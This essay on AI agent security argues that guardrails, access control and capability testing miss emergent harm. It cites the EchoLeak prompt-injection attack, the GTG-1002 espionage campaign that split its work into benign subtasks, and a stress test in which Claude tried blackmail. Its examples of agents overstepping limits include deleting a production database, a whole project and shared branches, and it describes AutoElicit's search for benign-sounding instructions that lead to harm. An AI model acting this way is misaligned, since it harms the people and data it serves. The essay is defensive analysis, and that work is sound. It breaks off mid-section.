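# Defending AI systems against harm that no malicious input causes

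## How security frameworks look for an attack, a forbidden action or a dangerous capability

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems from misuse and protecting people from harm the systems cause. It grew out of ordinary computer security and still uses most of its methods. A defender works out who might attack, where they would get in and what would stop them, then puts a check there. This works well for much conventional software. But companies now also run language models that send emails, change files and spend money, and these systems can do damage when nobody has attacked them. This can happen even when every input is harmless, every action is permitted and every component has passed its tests, and most existing defences were not designed for such cases.

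### Agents and threat models

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database query or a payment form. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that only collect information and those that change something outside the agent. It also distinguishes the planner, which breaks the user's task into steps, from the actor, which carries them out. One model or several may fill these roles. If a user asks for an update to a file, the planner works out the steps, and the actor reads the file with one tool, writes the new content and saves it with another. Most agents also have a memory, which stores facts and past actions for later tasks.

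*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) defines an agent as a system in which the model itself determines the course of action. A program that runs the same five steps every time is a workflow, even if a language model does one of them. A multi-agent system contains several agents whose actions affect one another, either because someone designed them to cooperate or because they share an environment.

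A threat model describes how someone could harm a system and what would prevent it. It includes an asset (the thing worth protecting), an attacker, an entry point and a control. One example is the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant that Sotiropoulos (2026) describes in *Agentic Security*, an outsider emails a company and hides an instruction in the message. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot reads the hidden text as part of its task and sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company. The asset is the company's correspondence, the attacker is a stranger with an email account, and the entry point is the body of the message. The controls Sotiropoulos lists include validating content before the model uses it and giving the agent fewer permissions. Hiding instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection,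 and a large part of the literature on agent security is about it.

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by how much of the agent they can reach. An external attacker can only change things the agent might retrieve, such as a web page or the description of a third-party tool. A user-level attacker can write into the prompt. An internal attacker can alter the model or its memory, which is the most damaging level of access and the hardest to get.

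Older threat-modelling methods fit agents badly. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, object that one of them, PASTA, assumes the attacker's goals are settled in advance and the flow of data is fixed, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it goes. They use a newer framework, MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents and people it deals with. This changes where a defender looks, but the two cases they tried on a working network-monitoring agent were still both attacks. In one, replayed traffic used up the agent's resources, and in the other, someone tampered with the log file that served as its memory.

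### Three defences

An input guardrail checks content before the model acts on it, and can accept, alter or block it. The content may be a user's prompt, a document, a web page or a tool's output. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) recommend several kinds of input guardrail as part of their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. The simplest detects prompt injection. Another uses a separate language model to extract only the fields the task needs, so that a hidden instruction never reaches the agent.

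Access control is a set of rules about which user or agent may perform which operation on which resource. An access control check examines a requested action after the agent has chosen it and before the tool runs. Traditionally, the check either allows or blocks the action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for checks at this point, also lets the check modify the action, defer it until more information arrives, or require stronger authorization. AARM would block some actions, such as deleting a production database, whatever the circumstances. For others, the check uses a record of the session, including what the user asked for and what data the agent has already read.

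Capability verification means finding out what a model, agent or tool can do. An organisation examines the component, usually under test conditions, and decides whether to release, restrict or reject it. This mostly happens before deployment, though a careful organisation repeats the tests when the component changes. Khoo and colleagues recommend that developers compare several models on safety, performance and how well they follow instructions, run unfamiliar tool servers in an isolated environment first, and put the agent through stress tests and adversarial scenarios from the field it will work in. Such tests check both whether a component is too weak for its job and whether it can do something dangerous that the job doesn't require.

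### One purchase order

Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler uses an AI purchasing agent. The agent can read the stock database, fetch suppliers' price lists and place orders of up to $10,000 with suppliers on an approved list. The warehouse manager tells it that bolts are running low and asks it to reorder.

The company's engineers had done the capability verification weeks earlier. They gave the agent a few hundred old reorder requests and compared its quantities with what human buyers had ordered. They also connected the ordering tool to a dummy supplier and checked that when the agent placed one order, the supplier received one order. The agent passed these tests, which a model that confused boxes of bolts with single bolts would have failed.

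The input guardrail checks the manager's message and finds nothing wrong with it. The agent queries the database and learns that 400 boxes remain and that the company sells about 500 a week. It then fetches the usual supplier's price list, which the guardrail also checks because it is an input too. If someone had planted a line in the list telling AI systems to send payment to a new account, the guardrail would have a chance to remove the line or block the document at this point, but the list contains only prices.

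The agent proposes an order for 2,000 boxes of bolts at $4 each. Access control checks the proposal against its rules: this agent may place orders, the supplier is on the approved list, and $8,000 is under the limit. An order for 3,000 boxes would have cost $12,000 and gone to a person for approval. Khoo and colleagues suggest further precautions for agents that spend money. The agent should only propose transactions, and a separate controller should execute them. A user should confirm each transaction before the company is committed, through a second channel if anything about it looks risky. They also suggest running fraud detection on the agent's proposals. The bolt order would go through even with all these precautions, as it should.

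### What the published frameworks cover

Most organisations start their threat models from a published list. The best-known list for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit project that has long catalogued common security flaws in web software. OWASP (2025) released the list in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts, and this edition is still current a year later.

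Most of the list describes attacks. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links six of the ten entries to a named attack or incident. EchoLeak illustrates "agent goal hijack", and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini illustrates memory poisoning. Sotiropoulos's later slides give a worked example for every entry, and eight of the ten examples begin with an attacker. One of the eight is tool misuse, in which the agent uses legitimate tools, with the right permissions, in a harmful sequence that stays within policy. That could easily happen by accident, but in the example an attacker's crafted request tricks the agent into treating valid records as old ones and deleting them.

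The first exception is "rogue agents", which Sotiropoulos illustrates with an incident at the coding company Replit, where an agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. No attacker took part, but there was a clear fault, and a rule could have blocked the one command that did the harm. The second is "cascading failures", where a single fault or malicious event spreads from agent to agent. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for a coordinated attack. The defence agents downstream accept the alert and start isolating networks and shutting down services, so the organisation causes its own outage. An attacker may have planted the false alert, or the model may have made a mistake. SC Media reported that OWASP's full entry also lists feedback loops among the symptoms of a cascade. The current list therefore covers harm that grows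 through interaction, although that harm still starts with something going wrong in one place. Cascading failures is also one of the four entries for which the launch post names no incident.

AIVSS, a companion OWASP system for scoring the severity of agent risks, defines cascading failures more narrowly in terms of attacks, but its details go further beyond them. Version 0.8 defines these failures as the effects of a security compromise in one agent, and all five example scenarios involve attackers or an agent that is already compromised. Yet the first risk under that heading is "harmful collaboration", in which many agents follow instructions that are individually safe and valid but together produce a damaging result. This very nearly describes harm without any attack or fault, but it gets only one sentence and no scenario. A note on future risks adds that economic feedback loops could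 arise where agents bid against one another for tasks or resources, and describes these loops as not yet well understood.

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework is broader because it covers accidents as well as attacks. Its draft register contains 46 risks. Khoo and colleagues require each risk to originate in an element of the system, lead to a recognised hazard and fit one of three failure modes: the agent fails to operate as intended, a malicious actor manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The register includes cascading errors, overload from too many database queries, and feedback loops in which agents keep reinforcing each other's decisions until they escalate or exhaust their resources.

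This scheme has no category that fits feedback loops well. Two agents can each do exactly what their designers intended and still drive each other to escalate, yet the nearest label is "agent failure", which implies that one of them failed. The recommended controls suit the problem better. They include continuous monitoring for signs of a cascade, and circuit breakers, which are rules that pause or slow a system when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Neither requires finding an agent at fault. But the register gives each control a single line and doesn't specify which quantity to measure or where to set the limit.

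Organisations also assess risks one at a time, rating each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood and setting aside those below their threshold. For a hypothetical research assistant, this cuts 38 applicable risks to 10. Prompt injection through malicious websites is one of the 10, partly because it has been demonstrated in real cases. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that some risk will remain after all the controls are in place, including risk from interactions between capabilities. They have not yet tested the framework empirically.

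Governments have taken a similar approach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to consider simpler options for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. According to *Joint Guidance*, a summary by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), the advice covers risks from how agents behave as well as threats and vulnerabilities.

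To measure coverage across the whole field, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism, the tendency of an agent to act differently on different runs, with an average score of 1.231 against an expected minimum of 2. These numbers deserve some caution because a language model drafted the original list of about 1,700 candidate threats, and a single certified professional did the first expert check. The overall figure of 65.3% also seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that no framework covers a majority of any single category. The prompts used to draft the list directed the model to reason adversarially about each part of the system, so the list probably underrepresents harm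 that has no adversary.

### The assumption the defences share

Nguyen and colleagues observe that most existing frameworks assume "identifiable adversarial inputs". The three defences make a somewhat broader assumption, that harm can be recognised in a single input, action or component. Each defence needs an identifiable trigger, a feature that separates harmful cases from harmless ones and is available when the defence must decide. The trigger might be a hidden sentence for a guardrail, a payment over the limit for access control, or a failed test for capability verification.

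This assumption is reasonable for many of the incidents that shaped the frameworks. EchoLeak relied on a hidden instruction, and a command caused the Replit deletion. Errico's specification relaxes the assumption a little. A check that uses the session's history can stop an email to an outside address when the agent has just read customer records, though each decision is still about a single action.

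The bolt order had no trigger, and approving it was correct. Suppose agents at fifty other wholesalers had read the same report of a coming steel shortage that Tuesday, and each had ordered a little extra while staying under its limit. All three defences would have produced the same results at every company, and bolts could still have run short.

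## What counts as harm without a malicious input

A bolt shortage like the one at the fifty wholesalers can happen in several ways. Someone might plant a false story about steel where purchasing agents will read it, which is an attack and leaves a forged document to find, however well the attacker hides it. The stock database might return 40 boxes when the shelves hold 400, which is a component fault. An agent might confuse boxes with single bolts, a mistake that anyone comparing the order with the shelves would notice. Or an agent might hoard bolts in pursuit of a goal its owner never gave it. In that case the problem is the agent's aims, which a test or a look at its reasoning might expose.

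Fifty agents that work correctly can together cause harm without any malicious input if they all read the same accurate report and each orders a little extra. This is emergent harm, which comes from a system working as built, and in which no single input, action or component would look harmful when judged alone.

A judge who could see the other forty-nine orders would have good reason to object to the fiftieth, but the definition assumes a judge who has only the item itself, the rules in force and whatever context the check normally gets. Because the definition depends on the rules in force, once a company has suffered a harm of this kind and written a rule against it, the next occurrence may be an ordinary rule violation. A system that is "working as built" may still work badly, because its builders may have left out something important.

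Other writers use "emergence" more loosely. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva apply it to systems whose behaviour differs in kind from that of their parts, as an ant colony's does from a single ant's. Their examples include a stress test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail company officials. A blackmail message is recognisable as harmful by itself, so under the narrower definition that case belongs with harmful aims.

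*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) calls harm unintentional whenever the person who deployed the agent did not want it, including when a browsing agent obeys an instruction hidden on a web page. This definition suits the paper's purpose of tracing agents to their owners. It is less useful for choosing a defence, because a hidden instruction is a malicious input that a guardrail can try to detect, while other unintentional harm may involve no such input.

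The espionage campaign GTG-1002 is a harder case. Chocron and colleagues recount that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and that the subtasks looked benign one at a time. This was not emergent harm, since people wanted the result and set the system to work on it. But a check that receives only the subtasks has no access to that intent, so it would have as much trouble here as with the bolts. The definition helps an investigator decide what to repair, but a defender may still be unable to tell an attack from an emergent harm while either is under way.

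### Three standards for road vehicles

The car industry already divides hazards along these lines. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually known as ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that fails on the motorway. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks, such as a forged braking command sent over a car's wireless link. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction or an attack, and expressly excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults covered by ISO 26262.

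ISO 21448 covers what ISO (2022) calls functional insufficiencies, in which either the specification leaves something out or the technology isn't good enough for what it meets on the road. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The hardware is sound and the software runs as written, but the car still slows sharply in fast traffic. ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 deals with deviations from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, and these cases may involve no deviation.

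Much of what ISO 21448 covers is still not emergent harm. Misreading a sign, for example, is a mistake that a test of the recognition system alone could reveal. Another of ISO's examples comes closer to emergent harm, in which a parking brake engages while the automated driving function is active. Both functions may work correctly, and the hazard comes from having them on together.

The standard also covers only one vehicle at a time. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour "at the vehicle level", and treats communication from other vehicles as an external factor. Under this definition, if ten thousand cars each take the fastest route and together block the road to a hospital, no vehicle has behaved hazardously. Feedback loops between sound agents also do not fit well into Khoo and colleagues' three failure modes for agents. A category like the one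 in ISO 21448 would help, but it would need to cover more than a single machine.

### Accidents in which no part failed

Safety engineers met this problem long before anyone built agents from language models. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which it is hard to name a broken component. In Washington state, a rental company's cars had an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device disabled cars being carried on moving ferries, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The Mars Polar Lander's software used sensitive sensors on the legs to determine when to shut down the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

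Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, estimates how likely each part is to fail, and combines the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only when the parts operate independently, behave the same in isolation as in the whole, and form no feedback loops, and when an analyst can examine their interactions two at a time. Many electromechanical machines come close enough to meeting these conditions, but the purchasing agents don't, because they read the same news and each order changes the stock and prices that the other agents see next.

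Leveson's alternative is a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts interact, and accidents as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an institution, acts on a process, receives feedback about the result, and tries to keep the system within safety constraints. In the handbook's example, if every airline flew whenever it liked, they might all try to land at Chicago at 5 pm. Each airline's choice would be reasonable, but the aircraft would be dangerously close together. Air traffic control keeps them apart, sometimes by giving a flight a worse route than the airline wanted. The fifty wholesalers had no such controller. STAMP still counts component failures as one of several ways control can break down.

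### The four steps of STPA, applied to a calendar agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the hazard analysis built on this theory. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt it to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, which involves no attacker, a user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when the user already has a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and includes details of the appointment.

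Doshi and colleagues move quickly from losses to requirements, but an analyst could take the example through all four steps of the handbook.

**Define the purpose.** The analyst first lists losses, meaning anything of value that a stakeholder would find it unacceptable to lose. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees want timely news, so another is hearing too late that a meeting has moved. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard here is an outgoing message containing information its recipient has no right to see. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that messages must contain only what the recipient may know. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a component or a cause at this stage. An analyst who wrote "the filter failed" would overlook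 every route to the leak that doesn't involve the filter.

**Modeling the control structure** means drawing a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The user instructs the agent, and the agent controls the calendar and the mail system. As feedback, the calendar supplies event details to the agent, and the agent reports to the user.

**Identifying unsafe control actions.** *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, describes an unsafe control action by its controller, the action, how it goes wrong (by being taken, omitted or mistimed), the context and the resulting hazard. In the calendar example, it would be unsafe for the agent to email the reason for a change when that reason is private to the user. The context makes this email unsafe, since the same email would be fine if the reason were a delayed train. Omitting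 the email is also unsafe, because Bob would turn up at noon.

The analyst then identifies loss scenarios, which are the ways the agent could come to send such an email. Perhaps the calendar tool returns every event in full without marking which details are private. The agent may have no information about who may see which details, and a considerate email normally explains why a meeting has moved. The user may have approved the new time without seeing the wording. Each scenario suggests a different repair.

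Doshi and colleagues turn their requirements into rules that software outside the agent would enforce. The agent must keep event details, and anything derived from them, from people who aren't attending. After every change, it must email each attendee once. The bluntest rule they consider forbids any email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. That would keep the appointment private, but it would also stop the agent from telling Bob, because it has to read the calendar to find the clash.

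They checked a model of the tools and rules in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. When the rules were left out, the search quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an external email. It found no violation once the rules were included, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. This result is about a model and depends on the data being labelled correctly. They planned to enforce the rules on a running agent but had not yet done so.

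Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, though as its developers they are not neutral judges. People using the method must still think of the losses in advance and agree that they are losses. Rismani and colleagues tried it on a sepsis warning system, an insulin-dosing algorithm and image generators. They point out that everyone agrees a crashing aeroplane is unsafe, whereas people dispute many of the harms of AI. Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent.

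A careful STPA at each company could still miss the bolt shortage. The handbook advises analysts to draw the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over, and no wholesaler's designers control the other forty-nine agents.

### Where the harm becomes visible

Emergent harms differ in how much someone has to examine to notice them. The calendar leak is visible in a single trajectory, the ordered record of what one agent read, reasoned and did during a task. Reading the calendar and sending an email were each fine, so noticing the leak requires following the appointment from one step to the next.

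This example is borderline under the definition, because a good filter might flag the words "STD treatment" in any work email. If the entry had instead read "Dr Levy, Building C", and the user's colleagues all knew that Building C was the cancer clinic, a filter reading only the email would have had no basis for blocking it.

Other harms take a long conversation to appear. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent instructed to reduce cancellations. The agent learns that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. One message saying that the team would be sad to see a customer go is ordinary marketing. A guardrail that checks each message separately would treat the fifth such message in a week as ordinary too, but the customer has received all five. A filter could catch an explicit threat, so the emergent case is a series of messages that contains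 none.

Sometimes even the person harmed can't see the harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients and used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. A patient who missed out saw a single decision, but the harm becomes visible when someone compares groups of equally ill patients. The developers missed the problem even though they were explicitly concerned about bias, which suggests that it was hard to see from the design alone, though one could also call the choice of costs a design mistake that a reviewer should have caught.

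The bolt shortage is what *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls an emergent multi-agent risk, a collective failure that comes from interaction between agents and that nobody can predict from any single agent. In the paper's notation, each agent *i* has a utility function *u*ᵢ, which scores outcomes by that agent's own goals, and the system has a separate objective, *U*sys. Every agent can do well by its own *u*ᵢ while *U*sys falls. For a wholesaler, *u*ᵢ might measure having enough bolts at a fair price, while *U*sys might measure whether building sites everywhere can get them.

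Their list of risks is wider than the definition used here. It includes sellers' agents that keep prices high without any agreement, which fits the definition. It also includes agents that fabricate details in a report to improve their own payoff, which doesn't fit, because a check on that one message could in principle find the fabrication.

The same thing can happen with beliefs. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes a population of agents that amplifies a false belief through a cascade, even though none of them would spread misinformation independently. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that even perfect alignment of each agent cannot prevent failure when feedback, network structure and collective incentives dominate behaviour. This is close to true by definition, since "dominate" already assumes that the individual agents' good conduct won't settle the outcome. How often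 those forces dominate is an empirical question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence from deployed multi-agent systems as limited. As older evidence from simpler software, the SIPRI essay cites the flash crash of 2010, when escalating interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute crash in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion.

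### Does every harm have a trigger?

A sceptic could say that harm without a trigger is impossible. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every harm has causes.
2. At least one of those causes is a particular event without which the harm would not have happened.
3. Engineers can describe the features of that event.
4. A check can look for any feature that engineers can describe.

It follows that every harm has a trigger and that "emergent" harms are just those nobody has written checks for yet, so the sensible response would be to write more checks.

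Much supports this view. Every hazardous behaviour that ISO 21448 covers starts with a triggering condition. After the ferry incident, anyone could have written a rule about anti-theft devices on ferries. Kroll and colleagues agree that accidents can happen when every component works, but they reject the idea that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger explosion were unforeseeable. People knew about the hazards, and their organisations didn't act. Some of those working on Challenger knew that its rubber O-ring seals could fail in the cold, and the temperature is easy to check before a launch. The cold was therefore a fully identifiable trigger, and calling the explosion emergent would excuse the people who ignored it.

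A harm may have causes even if no single event made the difference. Suppose each of the fifty wholesalers normally orders 2,000 boxes of bolts, or 100,000 in total, and suppliers can provide 105,000. After the steel report, each orders 2,200, for a total of 110,000. If any one company had kept to its usual order, the total would have been 109,800 and bolts would still have run short. The shortage would have been prevented only if at least twenty-five companies had kept to their usual orders.

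The sceptic can reply that the steel report did, because without it there would have been no shortage. That's true, and engineers could easily describe the report too. The problem is the last premise, because being able to look for a feature doesn't make it a useful trigger. An identifiable trigger has to separate harmful cases from harmless ones at the time the defence has to act. Purchasing agents might read reports of tight supply every month, and usually a few firms stock up and nothing else happens. A check that blocked all such reports would leave the agents ignorant of their market, and a check that let them all through would let this one through as well.

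ISO's triggering condition is looser than an identifiable trigger, because it allows for several conditions that build up gradually and for insufficiencies that are still unknown at a given point in a system's life. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows how testers can look for the unknown ones. AI agents generate layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages, and an autonomous navigation system runs through them in a simulator. A layout counts as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint at any point before the run ends, so the label depends on the outcome. This is a good way to find hazards before deployment and can identify some unknown triggers. But the simulator has to contain whatever the harm depends on, so a simulation of one wholesaler would never produce the shortage.

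The reply to the sceptic is only that investigators may find a cause that the deciding check could not have detected beforehand in any single input or action. In many cases, someone could have recognised the cause in advance. An engineer who asked what the Mars lander's software would do with the noise from its legs could have prevented the crash, and STPA is designed to prompt such questions. Good analysis should therefore make it possible to prevent some emergent harms with ordinary rules.

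The sceptic might instead count combinations as triggers, such as fifty larger-than-usual orders within a day of the same report. A check could look for that combination if it received the orders from all fifty companies. Such a check would be monitoring an interaction pattern, which is a regularity across several messages, sessions, users or agents, so the remaining disagreement would be mostly about the word "trigger".

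## Input guardrails and what a single input can reveal

Many input guardrails are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The classifier gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and inputs that resemble the harmful examples score higher. The operator chooses a threshold, and the guardrail blocks everything that scores above it.

Two rates describe how well a guardrail works. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Suppose a company tests its guardrail on 1,000 documents with hidden instructions and 1,000 ordinary documents. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 900 of the documents with hidden instructions and 50 of the ordinary ones, so the true-positive rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.3, the rates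 might rise to 97% and 20%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so the company needs a better way of scoring to reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked documents.

A guardrail that blocked 30% of inputs at random would have a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of 30% each. A guardrail whose two rates are equal is therefore doing no better than chance.

### When harmful and harmless users send the same words

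A user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain why classifiers that judge one interaction at a time miss some kinds of harm. Even a perfect classifier would miss these harms if it judged each interaction on its own.

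Call the input *x*. Let P(*x* | harmful) be the probability that a harmful use produces exactly that input, and P(*x* | harmless) the probability that a harmless use does. Then the argument goes as follows:

1. A guardrail that receives only *x* can do no more than block it with some probability, φ(*x*). With a fixed threshold, φ(*x*) is always 0 or 1.
2. The true-positive rate is the sum of φ(*x*) × P(*x* | harmful) over all possible inputs. The false-positive rate is the sum of φ(*x*) × P(*x* | harmless).
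3. If every input is equally likely in harmful and harmless use, the two sums are the same, whatever φ is.
4. The two rates are therefore equal, and the guardrail does no better than chance.

Better training data or a larger model would only change φ, which makes no difference here.

Suppose software testers send 1,000 requests that say "click this button" and click farms send another 1,000 with the same wording. The classifier gives all 2,000 the same score, such as 0.2. A threshold below 0.2 blocks every request from both groups, and a threshold above it blocks none. Blocking half of the requests at random stops, on average, half of each group's requests.

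In practice the wording will probably differ a little. For example, 30% of the testers' requests might name the page they are testing, while 20% of the click farms' requests name a page. If the requests are otherwise alike, the best test blocks those that name no page. It catches 80% of the click farms' requests and wrongly blocks 70% of the testers'. No test of the wording could achieve a gap larger than these ten points. In general, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P(*x* | harmful) − P(*x* | harmless)| over all inputs.

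Counting requests over a day works much better. Suppose a tester sends an average of 60 click requests a day and a click-farm account averages 3,000. If the requests arrive independently, the tester's daily total will almost always fall between 35 and 85, and the click farm's will stay close to 3,000. A limit of 500 requests a day would separate them almost perfectly.

The wording of the 3,000 requests contains no more evidence than the wording of one. Their average score is still 0.2, the same as the tester's. The useful evidence is how often the requests arrive, which no single request shows. Sumers and colleagues describe a common practice of classifying each interaction and then calculating what share of a user's requests were violations. This doesn't help here, because if no single click is a violation, the share is zero for both the tester and the click farm. Sumers and colleagues instead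 summarise a user's activity across many interactions.

A simple click count is also unreliable. A company running automated tests overnight might also click 3,000 times, and a click farm could spread its clicks over 100 accounts so that each makes only 30 a day, fewer than the human tester.

The operator of a click farm wants the harm, so this isn't emergent harm. But the guardrail has the same problem as with the warehouse manager's request for bolts, because the input looks the same whether or not harm follows. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that no sufficiently fast filter can catch every harmful prompt an adversary disguises. The likelihood argument holds even without an adversary or a disguise, as long as two kinds of user would type the same thing.

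Input guardrails are worth having because many malicious inputs differ from ordinary ones. Few ordinary invoices contain instructions to forward the company's email, so an invoice that does is strong evidence of an attack. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmlessly worded tasks that could lead to harm, then rewrote the same tasks as openly malicious requests. The agents did much less harm with the malicious versions, because the better-aligned models recognised and refused them.

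### AutoElicit: harm from harmless instructions

With a click farm, the user means harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where nobody does, using computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The paper defines an unintended behaviour as unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user intended and arises from a harmless instruction in a harmless environment, without an adversary. It can be one harmful action or a series of steps that each look fine. The paper counts only cases where the agent worked deliberately towards the harmful result, typically because it had misread the request, and excludes slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save.

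In one case, an agent was told to clean up untracked files in a software project and then upload the changes. Untracked files are files whose history the version-control system isn't yet recording. This project had no history at all, so every file was untracked. The agent recognised this, but ran the cleanup command anyway and deleted the whole project.

Most people would object to that command if they saw it beside the list of files, so the case falls outside emergent harm as defined earlier. It matters here because the instruction alone gave so little warning.

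Jones and colleagues built a system called AutoElicit to find such instructions. It starts from ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. A language model receives the task and a description of the starting screen, proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during the task, and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. The new wording may leave out a detail or give the agent more discretion, but it has to keep the user's goal and can't mention the harm. Three other language models score the result on several criteria, including whether a real user might say it and whether it can naturally be read in a safe way. The system keeps the versions that pass a majority vote. This produced 361 starting points, or seeds, from 66 tasks.

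In the second stage, an agent carries out the reworded instruction on a virtual machine. One model summarises what the agent did, and another judges whether it caused harm. If the agent caused no harm, AutoElicit uses the record of the attempt to reword the instruction again, runs the same quality checks on the new version and retries, for up to ten rounds.

For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search found harm for up to 72.5% of the seeds based on operating-system tasks, such as managing files or using the terminal, and up to 60.8% of those involving several applications. These figures include only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in repeated runs. About one seed in ten led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical. On the same two groups of tasks, the rates of harm for OpenAI's Operator were 81.6% and 67.8%. Claude 4.5 Opus, a more capable model than Haiku, reached 85.0%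 and 86.7% on a smaller sample of 120 seeds.

The real rates are probably lower because the automatic judge made mistakes. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the harms it reported and confirmed 79.5% of them. The gap was larger in one test of Opus on the most severe operating-system seeds, where the judge reported harm for 93.3% and people confirmed it for 56.7%.

A more important limit is that AutoElicit searched for these instructions. Between 68.8% and 86.2% of the successes needed at least one more rewording after the seed. The 72.5% measures how often a search of up to ten rounds finds a harmful case. Ordinary users aren't searching for one, so a company can't use that figure to estimate how many of its employees' requests will go wrong.

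The results seem to extend beyond one model. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had verified on Haiku or Opus and ran each one three times on each of seven other agents, without further rewording. Depending on the agent, 35.0% to 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed their 500 scenarios in advance instead of rewording them until an agent failed, so their results are somewhat closer to the rate in ordinary use. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's production passwords. Four coding agents, tested with several underlying models, went beyond what the user had authorised in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs. This still isn't an everyday rate, because every scenario contains something an overeager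 agent could damage.

An input guardrail would find little to flag in most of these cases. AutoElicit's instructions had already passed a very similar check, since its judges had to rate them benign. A stricter guardrail could block every vague request to clean something up, but people make such requests all the time, usually without harm. Still, a guardrail can detect vagueness and could trigger a clarifying question instead of blocking the request.

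### Asking the user

Jones and colleagues suggest that agents should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which one short question would have resolved the ambiguity. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

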